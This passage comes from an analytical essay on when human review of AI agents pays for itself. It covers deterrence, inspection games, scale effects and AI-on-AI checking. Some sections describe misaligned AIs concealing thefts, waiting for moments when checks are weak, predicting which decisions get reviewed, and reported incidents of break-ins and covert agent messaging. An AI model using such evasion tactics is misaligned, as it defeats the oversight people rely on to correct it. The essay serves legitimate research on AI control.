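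Greenblatt favours deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme. Stopping there also leaves more of the company's lead for testing the AIs and letting them work. If the company kept training instead, it would have less time left and so need a more capable AI, and training that AI would use up still more of the lead. The company could get caught repeating this cycle.

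Greenblatt thinks full deference is probably the best available option for a company that is badly rushed and can't get more time, but he calls the risks huge and says getting more time would be highly preferable. He tentatively gives AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the later risks with about a month's lead, provided that the initial handoff has gone well. Most of his post also assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately. This amounts to assuming a low p, and the value of human checks depends on p.

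In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a different argument that depends on the same condition. Some threats may call for decisions faster than any person can make them, and AIs could become wiser than people as well as quicker. The author would delay handoff until there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming and they have a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. If p were close to zero, the formula would also imply that checking loses more value than it saves, but a good record in lower-stakes decisions is weak evidence that p is that low.

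The list accompanying the diagram gives several ways the argument could fail. The leading company might be unreasonable and race ahead however its advisers weighed the risks. Larger models might scheme less, for instance if they learn from fewer and better-designed training tasks, which would remove the main advantage of handing off to weaker ones. The expected-value model also treats a catastrophe after one month as no worse than one after six, even though in those extra months the rival might stumble, governments might step in or the companies might agree to slow down. An early handoff to a schemer would lose those chances. The list also includes one consideration in favor of training a weaker AI, which is that a rival who stole it would gain less.

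The last and more general reply is that the conclusion depends on many uncertain steps all being right. The author suggests that people might do better to follow robust rules, such as not taking actions they expect to cause a catastrophe directly. This seems the most serious objection. In the formula above, moving d × a from 0.6 to 0.1 raised the break-even probability from 10% to 60%, and nobody can measure d × a, or either of the outside risks, accurately enough to rule out errors that large.

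Delaying superintelligence would change this calculation more than any of these replies. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends that the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without such action, the scenario expects it in 2030. Spread over ten years, 25 to 125 years of work would require 2.5 to 12.5 times the human pace. That is close to the tenfold speed-up the diagram allows when people check everything, so most of the case for handing off quickly would disappear.

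Delay can also leave people to die from causes that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, many from such causes. His model weighs those deaths against the safety gained by waiting. If people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, about 2.5% of them die each year. If we ignore the smaller value of the time they live during the wait, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 2.5% in relative terms. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year of safety work would have to bring it below 18%.

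Under most of Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay is at most a few years, and often there should be none. But he counts only people alive today, and he notes his earlier finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when people have a finished system to examine.

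## Which terms matter most

If a manager at the payments company asks which term matters most, the answer depends on whether they want to know which term most affects the size of V, which could turn V from a gain into a loss, or which the company can influence.

### Equal percentages, unequal ranges

Because the formula multiplies p, d, a and L, a 1% rise in any of them has the same effect. In the payments example, it adds $1,000 to the $100,000 of expected harm that the employee prevents, which raises V from $40,000 to $41,000, or 2.5%. A 1% rise in the friction cost C lowers V by $600, or 1.5%. These percentages grow as the role gets closer to breaking even. If C were $90,000, V would be $10,000, and a 1% rise in p, d, a or L would increase it by 10%.

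The company can estimate some terms more accurately than others. Payroll records might let it estimate C to within 10%, while its estimate of p could easily be off by a factor of ten. Suppose the company settles on the ranges below, which are invented.

| Term | Range | V at the low end | V at the high end | V is zero at | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1% to 20% | −$55,000 | $940,000 | 1.2% | 45% |
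| d | 5% to 80% | −$35,000 | $340,000 | 12% | 12% |
| a | 10% to 90% | −$40,000 | $120,000 | 30% | 8% |
| L | $5 million to $500 million | −$50,000 | $940,000 | $30 million | 34% |

The three columns for V change one term at a time and leave the rest at their values in the payments example. The last column lets all four vary at once and independently. It assumes that each is log-uniform, which means that equal ratios are equally likely: p has the same chance of lying between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 10% and 20%. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the variances (a standard measure of spread) simply add up. Each term contributes

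(ln(highest value / lowest value))² / 12.

The top of the range for p is 200 times the bottom, so p contributes 2.34 to the variance in the logarithm of the benefit. The range for d spans a factor of 16, which contributes 0.64. The four contributions add up to 5.15, so p accounts for 45% of the variance and d for 12%. If p ranged only from 1% to 4%, it would account for about 5%, and L would dominate.

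A change in any of the four terms could reverse the sign of V. To do this, the friction cost would have to rise by two-thirds, to $100,000, and a company should be able to tell from its accounts whether that is likely.

Across all combinations of p, d, a and L, the role loses money about 56% of the time, but V averages about $338,000. In the most extreme combination, the employee prevents $72 million of expected harm, and a few cases like that pull up the average. A company that maximises expected value would therefore keep the role even though it probably loses money.

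### What a company can change

In these ranges, p and L account for about 80% of the uncertainty, but the company may have little influence over either. The developer's training largely determines p, and the job the agent does largely determines L. The company has much more control over d and a, because it decides what the employee sees on the screen and whether anyone can freeze the account at night.

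Both d and a also have a lot of room to improve. In the payments example, d × a is 0.1, so raising both to 1 would prevent ten times as much harm, an extra $900,000 a year. Eliminating C would save $60,000. Improvements to d and a also reinforce each other. Doubling d to 0.4 adds $100,000, and raising a from 0.5 to 0.75 adds $50,000, but doing both adds $200,000.

EleutherAI draws a similar distinction in its model of whether people keep control of AI development. Things could turn out better because the world is easier to manage than in the central estimate, or because people invest more in monitoring and fixing problems. The payments company could achieve a high d through its own efforts, but a low p would be mostly good luck.

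The company should judge changes to p and L by total expected cost rather than by V, because a change that makes everyone safer can lower V. Suppose the company caps what the agent can transfer, so that it could steal at most $5 million. The employee would then prevent only $10,000 of expected harm, and V would fall to −$50,000. But without the employee, the total expected cost would be $100,000, compared with $960,000 today, which includes the thefts that get through and the cost of the employee. If the cap costs little in delayed payments, the company should adopt it first. Improving d and a makes most sense once the company has limited L as far as its business allows.

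### When the worst thefts are the hardest to notice

All these figures assume that d and L are unrelated. Suppose instead that 90% of misalignment is careless and 10% is concealed. A careless agent would steal $5 million, and the employee would have a 22% chance of noticing. An agent that conceals its misalignment would steal $455 million, and the employee would have a 2% chance of noticing. The averages are still 0.2 for d and $50 million for L.

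| | Share of cases | d | L | Share × d × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 0.22 | $5 million | $0.99 million |
| Concealed | 10% | 0.02 | $455 million | $0.91 million |
| Total | | | | $1.90 million |

Multiplying the two averages would give $10 million instead of $1.9 million. With p at 0.02 and a at 0.5, using the $1.9 million figure lowers the expected harm prevented from $100,000 to $19,000, and V falls from $40,000 to −$41,000. The break-even probability rises from 1.2% to 6.3%.

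The relevant detection probability weights each theft by the money at stake, which gives 1.9 / 50, or 3.8%. An estimate from the company's records would be much higher, because careless agents would account for 99% of the catches.

Better detection of concealed thefts is worth more than better detection of careless ones, even though concealed thefts are rarer. Raising the detection rate, d, from 22% to 24% for careless thefts prevents another $900 of expected harm a year, while raising it from 2% to 4% for concealed thefts prevents another $9,100. The role breaks even once the employee notices about 11% of concealed thefts.

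The correlation could also run the other way, since a theft that empties the account is hard to overlook. If the employee noticed 18% of the small thefts and 38% of the large ones, the average d would again be 0.2, but V would be $121,000. This assumption seems more natural for ordinary errors, but a misaligned agent capable enough to reach more money is probably also better at hiding what it does.

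Terrorism analysts have argued about the same problem. The US Department of Homeland Security has set priorities using the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the product ignores correlations among its terms. A defender of the formula complained that the critics relied on toy examples. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample can't show how strong the correlation is in practice, and neither can the split between careless and concealed thefts.

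Average success rates can mislead a defender about which attack to guard against. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks. Type B was still the easier attack for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Type A had the higher average because elite attackers carried out nearly all the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B attacks. If a defender guarded against type A because of its higher average and this pushed attackers to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

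### Deterrence

Unlike an engine, a misaligned AI might take the employee into account when choosing how to act. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on a check. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

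Suppose that successful misconduct brings the AI a gain G, that a failed attempt costs it P, and that the chance of failure is s. On average, the attempt brings it (1 − s) × G − s × P, which is positive only if

s < G / (G + P).

If the AI's penalty for failure (P) equals its gain from success (G), misconduct has a positive expected value whenever the chance of failure (s) is below 50%. This threshold falls to 20% if the penalty is four times the gain, and to 5% if it is 19 times the gain. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses payoffs of this form, in which an offender who escapes keeps the profit and one whom the inspector catches pays a fine. A theft that nobody can reverse is harder to deter because the offender keeps the profit even when caught. The threshold is then G / P, so a penalty of four times the gain deters theft only when s is above 25%.

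If the power to act in the payments example is the chance of stopping the whole theft, then s is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Suppose a misaligned agent would lose 19 times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, perhaps because the company would withdraw it and end its later opportunities. The agent is then deterred whenever s is above 5%, so at 10% it never steals. Without the employee, it would steal, and the company would lose an expected $1 million a year. The role is worth $940,000 a year after its $60,000 cost, even though the employee never catches anything. A manager who counted only catches would value the role at −$60,000.

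Even a little deterrence can outweigh the employee's other effects combined. With both careless and concealed thefts in the model, the role loses $41,000 a year, but it would break even if the employee's presence deterred just over 4% of misaligned agents of each kind.

It is unknown how many misaligned AIs would respond in this way. An agent that expects its company to replace it next month has little to lose, so P is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. A larger prize raises G, so deterrence weakens as the stakes rise. Deterrence also requires the AI to weigh consequences realistically. A model that describes real systems as a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, would have little reason to fear real penalties.

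The company may also undo its own deterrence. After several years without a catch, a manager might cut the role, and misconduct would then be profitable. In a game where neither side can commit to a strategy, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that the offending rate then equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. In the payments example, this rate is $60,000 / $5 million, or 1.2%, which is the break-even probability. With a 2% chance that the agent is misaligned, a misaligned agent would steal 60% of the time. The company would employ a reviewer half the time. On average, the role would be worth nothing, and the company would still lose $600,000 a year.

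A harsher penalty doesn't reduce the offending rate in this outcome, because the company responds by checking less. This is the paradox in the paper's title. Ishikawa and Fontanari find an exception in simulated populations of limited size, where citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better. There, heavy penalties suppress crime, and so do light penalties not much larger than the gain from offending. Crime is most likely to take over at penalties in between. A single company with one agent isn't much like a population of imitators, so this is weak evidence about AI.

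A binding promise to keep checking is more useful. If the company commits to reviewing on slightly more than half of all days, chosen at random, s stays just above 5% and the agent never steals. This costs about $30,000 a year, whereas the company loses an average of $600,000 when it keeps adjusting its checks to the apparent danger. A contract or a regulation could make the promise credible, but it would have to stay in force even after a long run of reviews that found nothing.

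### Waiting for a better moment

A misaligned AI that behaves well today may only be waiting for a chance to misbehave. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods, and an opponent who can see when each inspection is used. One possible application is a country that diverts nuclear material little by little until it has enough for a bomb.

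In the smallest case, the inspector has one inspection for two months, and the penalty equals the gain from a violation. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector inspects in the first month with probability one-third. If the inspector commits to this, the other side obeys the rules in the first month. If the inspection happens then, the other side violates in the second month at no risk, because no inspection is left. If it doesn't, the inspector still has it for the second month, so the other side obeys again. The chance of a violation is therefore one in three, and the inspector never catches one.

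Von Stengel proves this for any number of periods and inspections. The other side obeys while inspections remain and violates once they run out. Committing still helps the inspector. If a caught violation does half the damage of a successful one, committing reduces the expected damage in the two-month case from two-thirds of the damage of a successful violation to one-third. But a clean record during the inspections is no evidence of how the other side will behave afterwards.

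Waiting also makes an average detection rate misleading. Brown and Cox point out that an attack's chance of success, given that it occurs, depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose the employee's chance of noticing a theft varies daily, with every value between 0% and 40% equally likely. An agent that steals on a random day faces an average chance of 20%, but one that waits until the chance is below 5% faces 2.5% on average and has to wait only about eight days. The employee prevents $12,500 of expected harm a year against the patient agent, so V is −$47,500. An employee with a constant 15% chance of noticing a theft would prevent $75,000, despite the lower average.

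Steady protection is worth more against a patient AI than protection that is excellent on most days but weak on others. This assumes that the AI can tell good moments from bad ones, which unpredictable checks make harder. Waiting also exposes the AI to the risk of being replaced. If it held out for a chance of failure below 0.1%, it would wait 400 days on average. A company that replaced its agent every six months would have about a 63% chance of removing it before such a day came.

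A defender should also spread its effort differently if the adversary can learn more before acting. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Without protection, either attack would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one attack by protecting heavily against it, or to 200,000 for each by protecting partly against both. An attacker who knows no more than the defender chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

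But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, it switches to A 40% of the time. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000. The same reasoning applies to a company that reviews only its riskiest payments.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

With inputs this uncertain, the calculation can seem to justify almost any conclusion. The result depends even on the distribution assumed for p. Treating every value between 0.1% and 20% as equally likely, instead of using a log-uniform distribution over the same range, raises the average V from $338,000 to about $1 million, even though the company has learned nothing new. The share of the uncertainty that comes from p falls from 45% to 23%, and L becomes the largest contributor at 48%.

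Larger models also depend on uncertain inputs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines whether natural selection would favour AI systems aligned enough for people to survive. Because some of its inputs are so hard to estimate, it uses illustrative ranges and draws 400,000 combinations from them. Its condition for human survival holds in 2.4% of these combinations under the baseline ranges. This figure isn't a forecast, because it depends on the chosen ranges and, as the paper notes, on how the parameters are sampled.

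Asking experts may not help much. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a US conflict-forecasting system, which found that a simple model could nearly meet the accuracy targets by predicting no change. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict. A model of AI risk that fitted years of uneventful data could fail in the same way.

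Brown and Cox would replace the product formula with models of how an attacker chooses. By contrast, the US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk down. It described risk as a function of the three, which allows for relationships more complicated than multiplication. The same view seems fair for p, d, a and L, provided that whoever estimates them considers how they vary together.

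The best defence of a model with guessed inputs is that it can show which measurement might change the decision. EleutherAI defends its own model this way, as more useful for finding the uncertainties that flip the prediction than for identifying a likely future. Decision theorists have a more exact tool, the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision-maker would do, on average, by learning a quantity before choosing. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) recommends it to medical decision-makers because other measures reflect how likely a decision is to change but not how much the change is worth.

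This section uses the log-uniform ranges again, with the terms independent. The average V is positive, so without further information the company keeps the employee. The table shows what the company would gain by learning one term exactly while the others stayed uncertain.

| Term learned | The company would drop the role if | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| p | p is below 0.57% | $10,300 |
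| L | L is below $16 million | $6,300 |
| d | never within the range | $0 |
| a | never within the range | $0 |

The term d contributes 12% of the uncertainty, but learning it alone has no value for this decision. Even if d is 5%, the lowest value in its range, the employee is worth keeping when the other terms are at their averages. Brown and Cox note that information has no value if it can't change a decision, even when it improves a prediction.

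The terms that matter most change as the company learns more. Suppose it has settled on 2% for p, 0.5 for a and $50 million for L. Learning d is then worth about $6,300 a year, because the company would drop the role if d turned out to be below 12%. It would also help with other decisions, such as whether to pay for a better review screen.

These are upper limits, because no real test gives perfect information, and they also depend on guesses. If every value of p in its range is equally likely, learning p exactly is worth less than $600 a year, because the company would almost never find p low enough to drop the role. So the method can't help a company that has no idea what ranges to use. The break-even values in the first table are more robust, because they don't depend on how likely the company thinks each value is.

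The practical choice also depends on what the company can measure, and it cannot get an exact value of p. *Kovrr's Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), from a company that sells AI risk software, argues that most review programmes already produce the figures they need except the detection rate. It suggests an easy check: reviewers who almost never overrule the AI and spend very little time on each item are probably missing a lot. A low overrule rate alone proves little when nearly every payment is sound, but the company can measure d directly by planting errors.

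If misalignment is split between careless and concealed, a company that planted only crude thefts would measure a detection rate (d) of about 22% and keep a role that loses $41,000 a year. Testing concealed thefts could change its decision, because the detection rate for these has to reach 11% for the role to pay for itself through catches. If the employee caught two of 100 well-hidden transfers, the true rate would very probably be below about 7%, which is too low on these estimates, though the test wouldn't measure how many thefts the employee deterred.

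## How the value changes with the scale of deployment

The payments employee reviews all 100,000 payments that the agent makes in a year. If the agent made ten million payments and the employee was still the only reviewer, they would see one payment in 100. The role could then be worth more or less, depending on whether the agent's misdeeds share a cause and whether it needs one misdeed or many to do its damage.

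### Unrelated harms, shared flaws and decisive acts

Let N be the number of decisions an AI makes in a year and H the number that people can review, here 100,000. The review share r is H/N. Suppose people pick decisions to review at random, notice a misaligned decision they review with probability d = 0.2, and can prevent all the harm from any they notice. In the cases of unrelated harms and shared flaws, suppose also that one decision in 10,000 is misaligned.

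| | N = 100,000 | N = 10 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review share (r) | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Unrelated harms: share prevented | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Shared flaw: chance of at least one catch in a year | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Shared flaw: average number of misdeeds up to the first catch | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| One decisive act: chance of catching it | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Harms are unrelated if catching one doesn't help to prevent the others, perhaps because they come from thousands of small agents with different faults. The share that people prevent is r × d, so it falls in proportion to H/N as N grows. But whether N is 100,000 or a billion, the 100,000 decisions that people review include about ten misdeeds, and they catch two of them. The role is therefore worth as much as before. The number of misdeeds that get through grows from eight a year to almost 100,000, so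 a company would be right to keep the role, but keeping it wouldn't bring the agents under control.

Common-cause misalignment gives a very different result. If every copy of the agent has the same flaw, one catch can expose them all. Let m be the share of decisions that are misdeeds. Then

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − m × d)^H.

N doesn't appear in this formula. With m at one in 10,000, people catch two misdeeds a year on average if nobody stops the agent, and the chance of catching at least one is about 86%. Each misdeed has a probability r × d of both coming up for review and attracting notice, so the average number of misdeeds up to and including the first catch is

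1 / (r × d) = N / (H × d).

Reviewers take six months on average to make their first catch at every scale, but a larger deployment does far more in that time. A fixed number of reviewers can therefore keep the chance of discovery the same while the harm done before discovery grows with N.

The role also becomes more valuable as N grows. If the first catch ends the misconduct, the employee cuts a flawed agent's misdeeds for the year by 57% on average. Suppose each misdeed costs $10,000 and there is a 2% chance that the agent has the flaw. The employee then prevents about $1,100 of expected harm a year at 100,000 decisions, $114,000 at ten million and $11.4 million at a billion. If the job costs $60,000, it loses money at 100,000 decisions but saves far more than it costs at a billion.

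Catching the agent later does not help if the harm comes from a single decisive act. The agent acts once, and people review that decision and notice the problem with probability r × d. With the original payments figures (a 2% prior, $50 million at stake and half the money still recoverable), the employee prevents $100,000 of expected harm if the agent makes 100,000 decisions, $1,000 if it makes ten million and $10 if it makes a billion.

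### What has to be true for one catch to be enough

The 86% figure depends on people choosing at random which decisions to review. It falls to zero at any N if the agent can predict which decisions they will review, or while the agent waits for a better moment.

The value of human review also depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Anthropic found acts as severe as its models' 2026 break-ins in roughly one transcript in 69 million. At that rate, an AI making a billion decisions a year would commit about 14 such acts, and people reviewing 100,000 decisions would have about a 0.03% chance of catching one. Random review is nearly useless for finding misconduct this rare, even when every copy has the same flaw, though it is good at finding frequent misconduct.

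After noticing a bad payment, the employee also has to recognise it as a sign that something is wrong with the agent. OpenAI's staff saw their agents exchanging messages in June 2026 and let the run continue. If people dismiss nine in ten of the bad payments they catch as isolated mistakes, the chance of a useful alarm in a year falls from 86% to 18%, and the average number of misdeeds before that alarm rises tenfold.

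No company could stop every copy at every alarm either. At the employee's rate of about 1,000 false alarms a year, with a 2% chance of a flawed agent and an 86% chance of catching it, there would be about 58,000 false alarms for each real discovery. The company needs a quick and easy way to check an alarm first, such as searching the records of other copies for the same pattern. Scale helps here, because an agent that has already committed 50,000 similar misdeeds has left a lot of evidence.

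Finally, the response has to reach every copy. Suppose 10,000 companies each run a copy of one agent, make 100,000 decisions a year and employ someone to review them all. If the companies share what they find, the first catch comes after an average of five misdeeds across all of them. If they don't, each company suffers an average of five before its own first catch, or 50,000 in total, with the same number of reviewers. Sharing achieves little if some copies can't be reached, for example because people have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines.

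### How scale changes the loss, the cost and the power to act

The calculation for the decisive act kept the loss L at $50 million, but an agent that handles 100 times as many payments can probably steal more. If L grows in proportion to N, this growth exactly offsets the fall in r. The employee again prevents $100,000 of expected harm at every scale, but the expected loss without the employee grows from $1 million to $10 billion. L could also grow faster than N if copies working together can do things that none could do alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists groups of agents that take over shared infrastructure or acquire collective abilities among the failures to guard against. This concern is about future systems, and nobody has measured how L rises with the number of copies.

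The friction cost C depends on whether the company lets the share of payments it reviews fall. At 60 cents a payment, reviewing a billion payments would cost $600 million a year and take about 4,600 full-time employees. If the company keeps a single reviewer, C stays close to $60,000, apart from the cost of stopping the agent, which now interrupts far more business. People will therefore want stronger evidence before stopping it, which lowers the power to act, a.

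Speed also lowers a. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a year makes about 11 an hour, while one that makes a billion a year makes about 114,000 an hour. A one-hour response that is fast enough at the first scale can therefore be far too slow at the second. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene, and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents fail.

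Large deployments also spread beyond the organisation that started them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that operate under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A company can switch off its own agents, but under shared rules it needs the other organisations to act, and on the open internet there may be nobody it can ask to intervene. An employee who notices a given misdeed can therefore prevent much less of the harm on the open internet than in the other two settings.

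### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

The common reply that more accurate AI will leave people with less to catch doesn't hold if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives an example in which companies using AI send a review agency three times as many applications as before, and the agency improves its screening enough to halve its error rate. If the agency used to approve 1,000 harmful applications out of 100,000, it would now approve 1,500 out of 300,000, an increase of 50%.

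A manager who looks only at records of caught errors could think that a growing problem is shrinking. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, and people who review every decision catch 200 of them and miss 800. If the volume triples and the error rate halves, the AI makes 1,500 errors. If people can still review only 100,000 decisions and catch a fifth of the errors in them, they catch about 100, and 1,400 go uncaught.

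Volume can jump quickly. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and that trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If reviewers had already been fully occupied in November, the error rate would have had to fall by almost two-thirds within a month to keep the number of errors level.

The agency in this example also makes about three times as many sound approvals, and an expected-value calculation has to count those too, so the rise in harmful approvals does not prove that people are worse off. But a falling error rate does not show that total harm is falling. It is even weaker evidence about hidden misalignment, because an agent can make fewer honest mistakes every year while its aims stay the same.

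### When checking stays expensive

A company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), shows what can happen when N outgrows H. As programmers used AI to write more code, their colleagues had more proposed changes to review. The company added some human review but mostly moved the work to automated tools. The number of silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing a comment, roughly doubled. Changes also took longer to complete.

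The company accepted about the same share of changes as before. The number of changes it later reversed per programmer rose 1.4-fold, while the total number of changes rose 1.8-fold. According to the study, these figures are not good evidence that the lost scrutiny had little effect, because reversals miss many defects and programmers may have chosen safer changes to give to AI. The figures are even weaker evidence about hidden misalignment, because people reverse only the changes they have recognised as bad.

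Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory around this imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience.

A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to fail. An expert can sometimes see the failure coming, so experience lowers the cost of verification. The formula for this cost doesn't include computing power, so the cost doesn't fall when automation gets cheaper.

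A company will automate a task if the AI costs less than a person. People can oversee the result only if checking it costs less than the company is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheaper to automate but too expensive to check. Suppose that AI can already do the easiest 40% of tasks for less than a person's wage. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power raises that share to 80%, and doubling it again raises the share to 100%. If people can afford to check half the tasks at every level of difficulty, the share of all tasks that AI does and nobody can afford to check grows from 20% to 40% and then 50%.

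Verification may get more expensive, because reviewers lose skill when they practise less. In this model, if automation halves their practice and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much at the same wage.

The quantity that Catalini and colleagues worry about is misaligned work that nobody verifies:

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × volume of AI work.

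This resembles the expected loss that remains after human review, except that the model assumes verified work does no harm, which amounts to a reviewer with d and a both equal to 1. That assumption makes the model too optimistic. If 5% of AI work is misaligned and people check half of all AI work, the formula implies that 2.5% of all AI work is both misaligned and unverified. If the reviewer notices only a fifth of the misaligned work they check, and can always stop what they notice, 4.5% gets through.

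Some tasks avoid this problem because their answers are easy to check, even when they were hard to find. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example, but they also describe code that passes every test yet contains a hidden weakness. A misaligned AI would produce work of that kind, so easy tests of ordinary quality don't remove the problem.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

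Companies can replace human checks with AI checks, which get cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues argue that this creates false confidence when the checker shares the flaws of the AI it checks, because the share of work that appears to have passed a check rises while alignment gets worse. In their model, relying on AI checkers multiplies the rate at which alignment decays by a factor far above 1, which they assume and have not measured.

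Correlated errors are a good reason not to rely on AI checks alone, but at a billion decisions a year, human review covers very few of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI checker shares the agent's flaw and misses every misaligned act, and that otherwise it catches 89% of them, as Anthropic's automated check did with obviously dangerous commands. The checker then has an 8.9% chance of catching a single decisive act, while people reviewing 100,000 random decisions have a 0.002% chance.

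People are better than a machine checker at catching repeated misconduct from a shared flaw, because the checker may have the flaw too. If it does, it will never flag the misconduct, while human review of a sample still has an 86% chance of exposing the agent within a year. The 100,000 human reviews can therefore be worth paying for even if a machine has already checked all billion decisions, provided that the reviewers don't just accept the machine's verdict.

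### Criticism of the theory

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, calls the paper fun and takes its main concern seriously, but asks whether it is "theory slop". Parts of it read to Clark like AI-generated text, and the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. Clark adds that there is no way to know. (Catalini and colleagues thank four AI models in the paper for help with the manuscript.)

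The blog post *Theory Slop*, drafted with AI assistance, objects more specifically that the paper doesn't cite Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, in which one failed step can destroy the value of a whole product. This is a fair criticism of the scholarship, but it doesn't affect the result. The post also objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers already risk their licences when they sign off on bad work, so releasing unverified work isn't in their interest. This objection has some force in licensed professions, but much less for a payments agent or a coding agent.

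If an AI may be misaligned in hidden ways, people need to verify its work even when its judgment is excellent, because they don't know what it is trying to do. The more capable the AI is, the more reason they have to check. The same post describes the need to verify such an AI's work as a contradiction, which it would be if people checked only for competence.

The equations have a more serious problem. In the model, alignment decays in proportion to the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can verify. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and people can verify only the other half. The difference is zero, so the model predicts no decay, and alignment eventually becomes perfect as long as people spend any time on oversight, even though they can't verify anything the AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can mislead in this way and that the danger comes from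 automated work that people can't verify. This problem makes the model unreliable until AI can do every task.

The theory is also not a forecast. The working paper by Catalini and colleagues takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, doesn't fit the model to data, and only sketches several extensions. Its central result follows largely from including computing power in one cost formula but not the other. That choice is plausible for human review, but whether it holds for review in general depends on how far people can trust AI checkers, which the paper fixes by assumption.

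### EleutherAI's model of two pools

EleutherAI modelled a harder case, in which AI systems develop and monitor their own successors. Human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows, so the ratio of human to AI labour halves each time AI labour doubles. This is the same fall in H/N as before, but a misaligned system can now also shape its successors.

The model divides AI labour into two pools. Cooperative work supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative work is misbehaviour that a thorough later audit would flag, and it tends to produce uncooperative successors. The pools are shares of tasks, so one AI can contribute to both. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative successors, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AIs find and fix some of the misbehaviour, while uncooperative AIs work on avoiding detection.

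In the central estimate, the uncooperative pool starts at 5% of AI labour and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI counts anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The equations hold the share steady once it reaches about 25%. Of every 100 units of AI labour, 75 are then cooperative, and about 6% of their output, or 4.7 units, joins the uncooperative pool. The other 25 units reproduce themselves. Monitoring and repair remove about 19% of the resulting 29.7 uncooperative units, leaving 24. Some repairs discard work, which reduces total output to about 96 units, so the uncooperative share remains 25%.

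In the model, monitoring initially covers half of all misbehaviour. Coverage falls to about a third by the time the uncooperative share reaches 25%, because uncooperative AIs work on evasion and fewer cooperative AIs work against them.

The result is most sensitive to leakage and to how well uncooperative work reproduces itself. Halving leakage would bring the long-run share below 10%. So would making uncooperative work about 30% worse at reproducing itself, tripling the monitoring effort, or fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even an extremely high rate of fixing would leave the share at about 8%, because problems have to be found before they can be fixed.

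The long-run share does not depend on how well people monitor compared with AI, or on how much leakage comes from human work, because human labour becomes such a small part of the total. This weakens the case for human roles that consist only of doing a shrinking part of the monitoring. But the result assumes that the amount of human labour and the policies around it stay fixed. The model leaves out responses that could change the outcome, such as a person with the authority to pause development doing so when misbehaviour rises.

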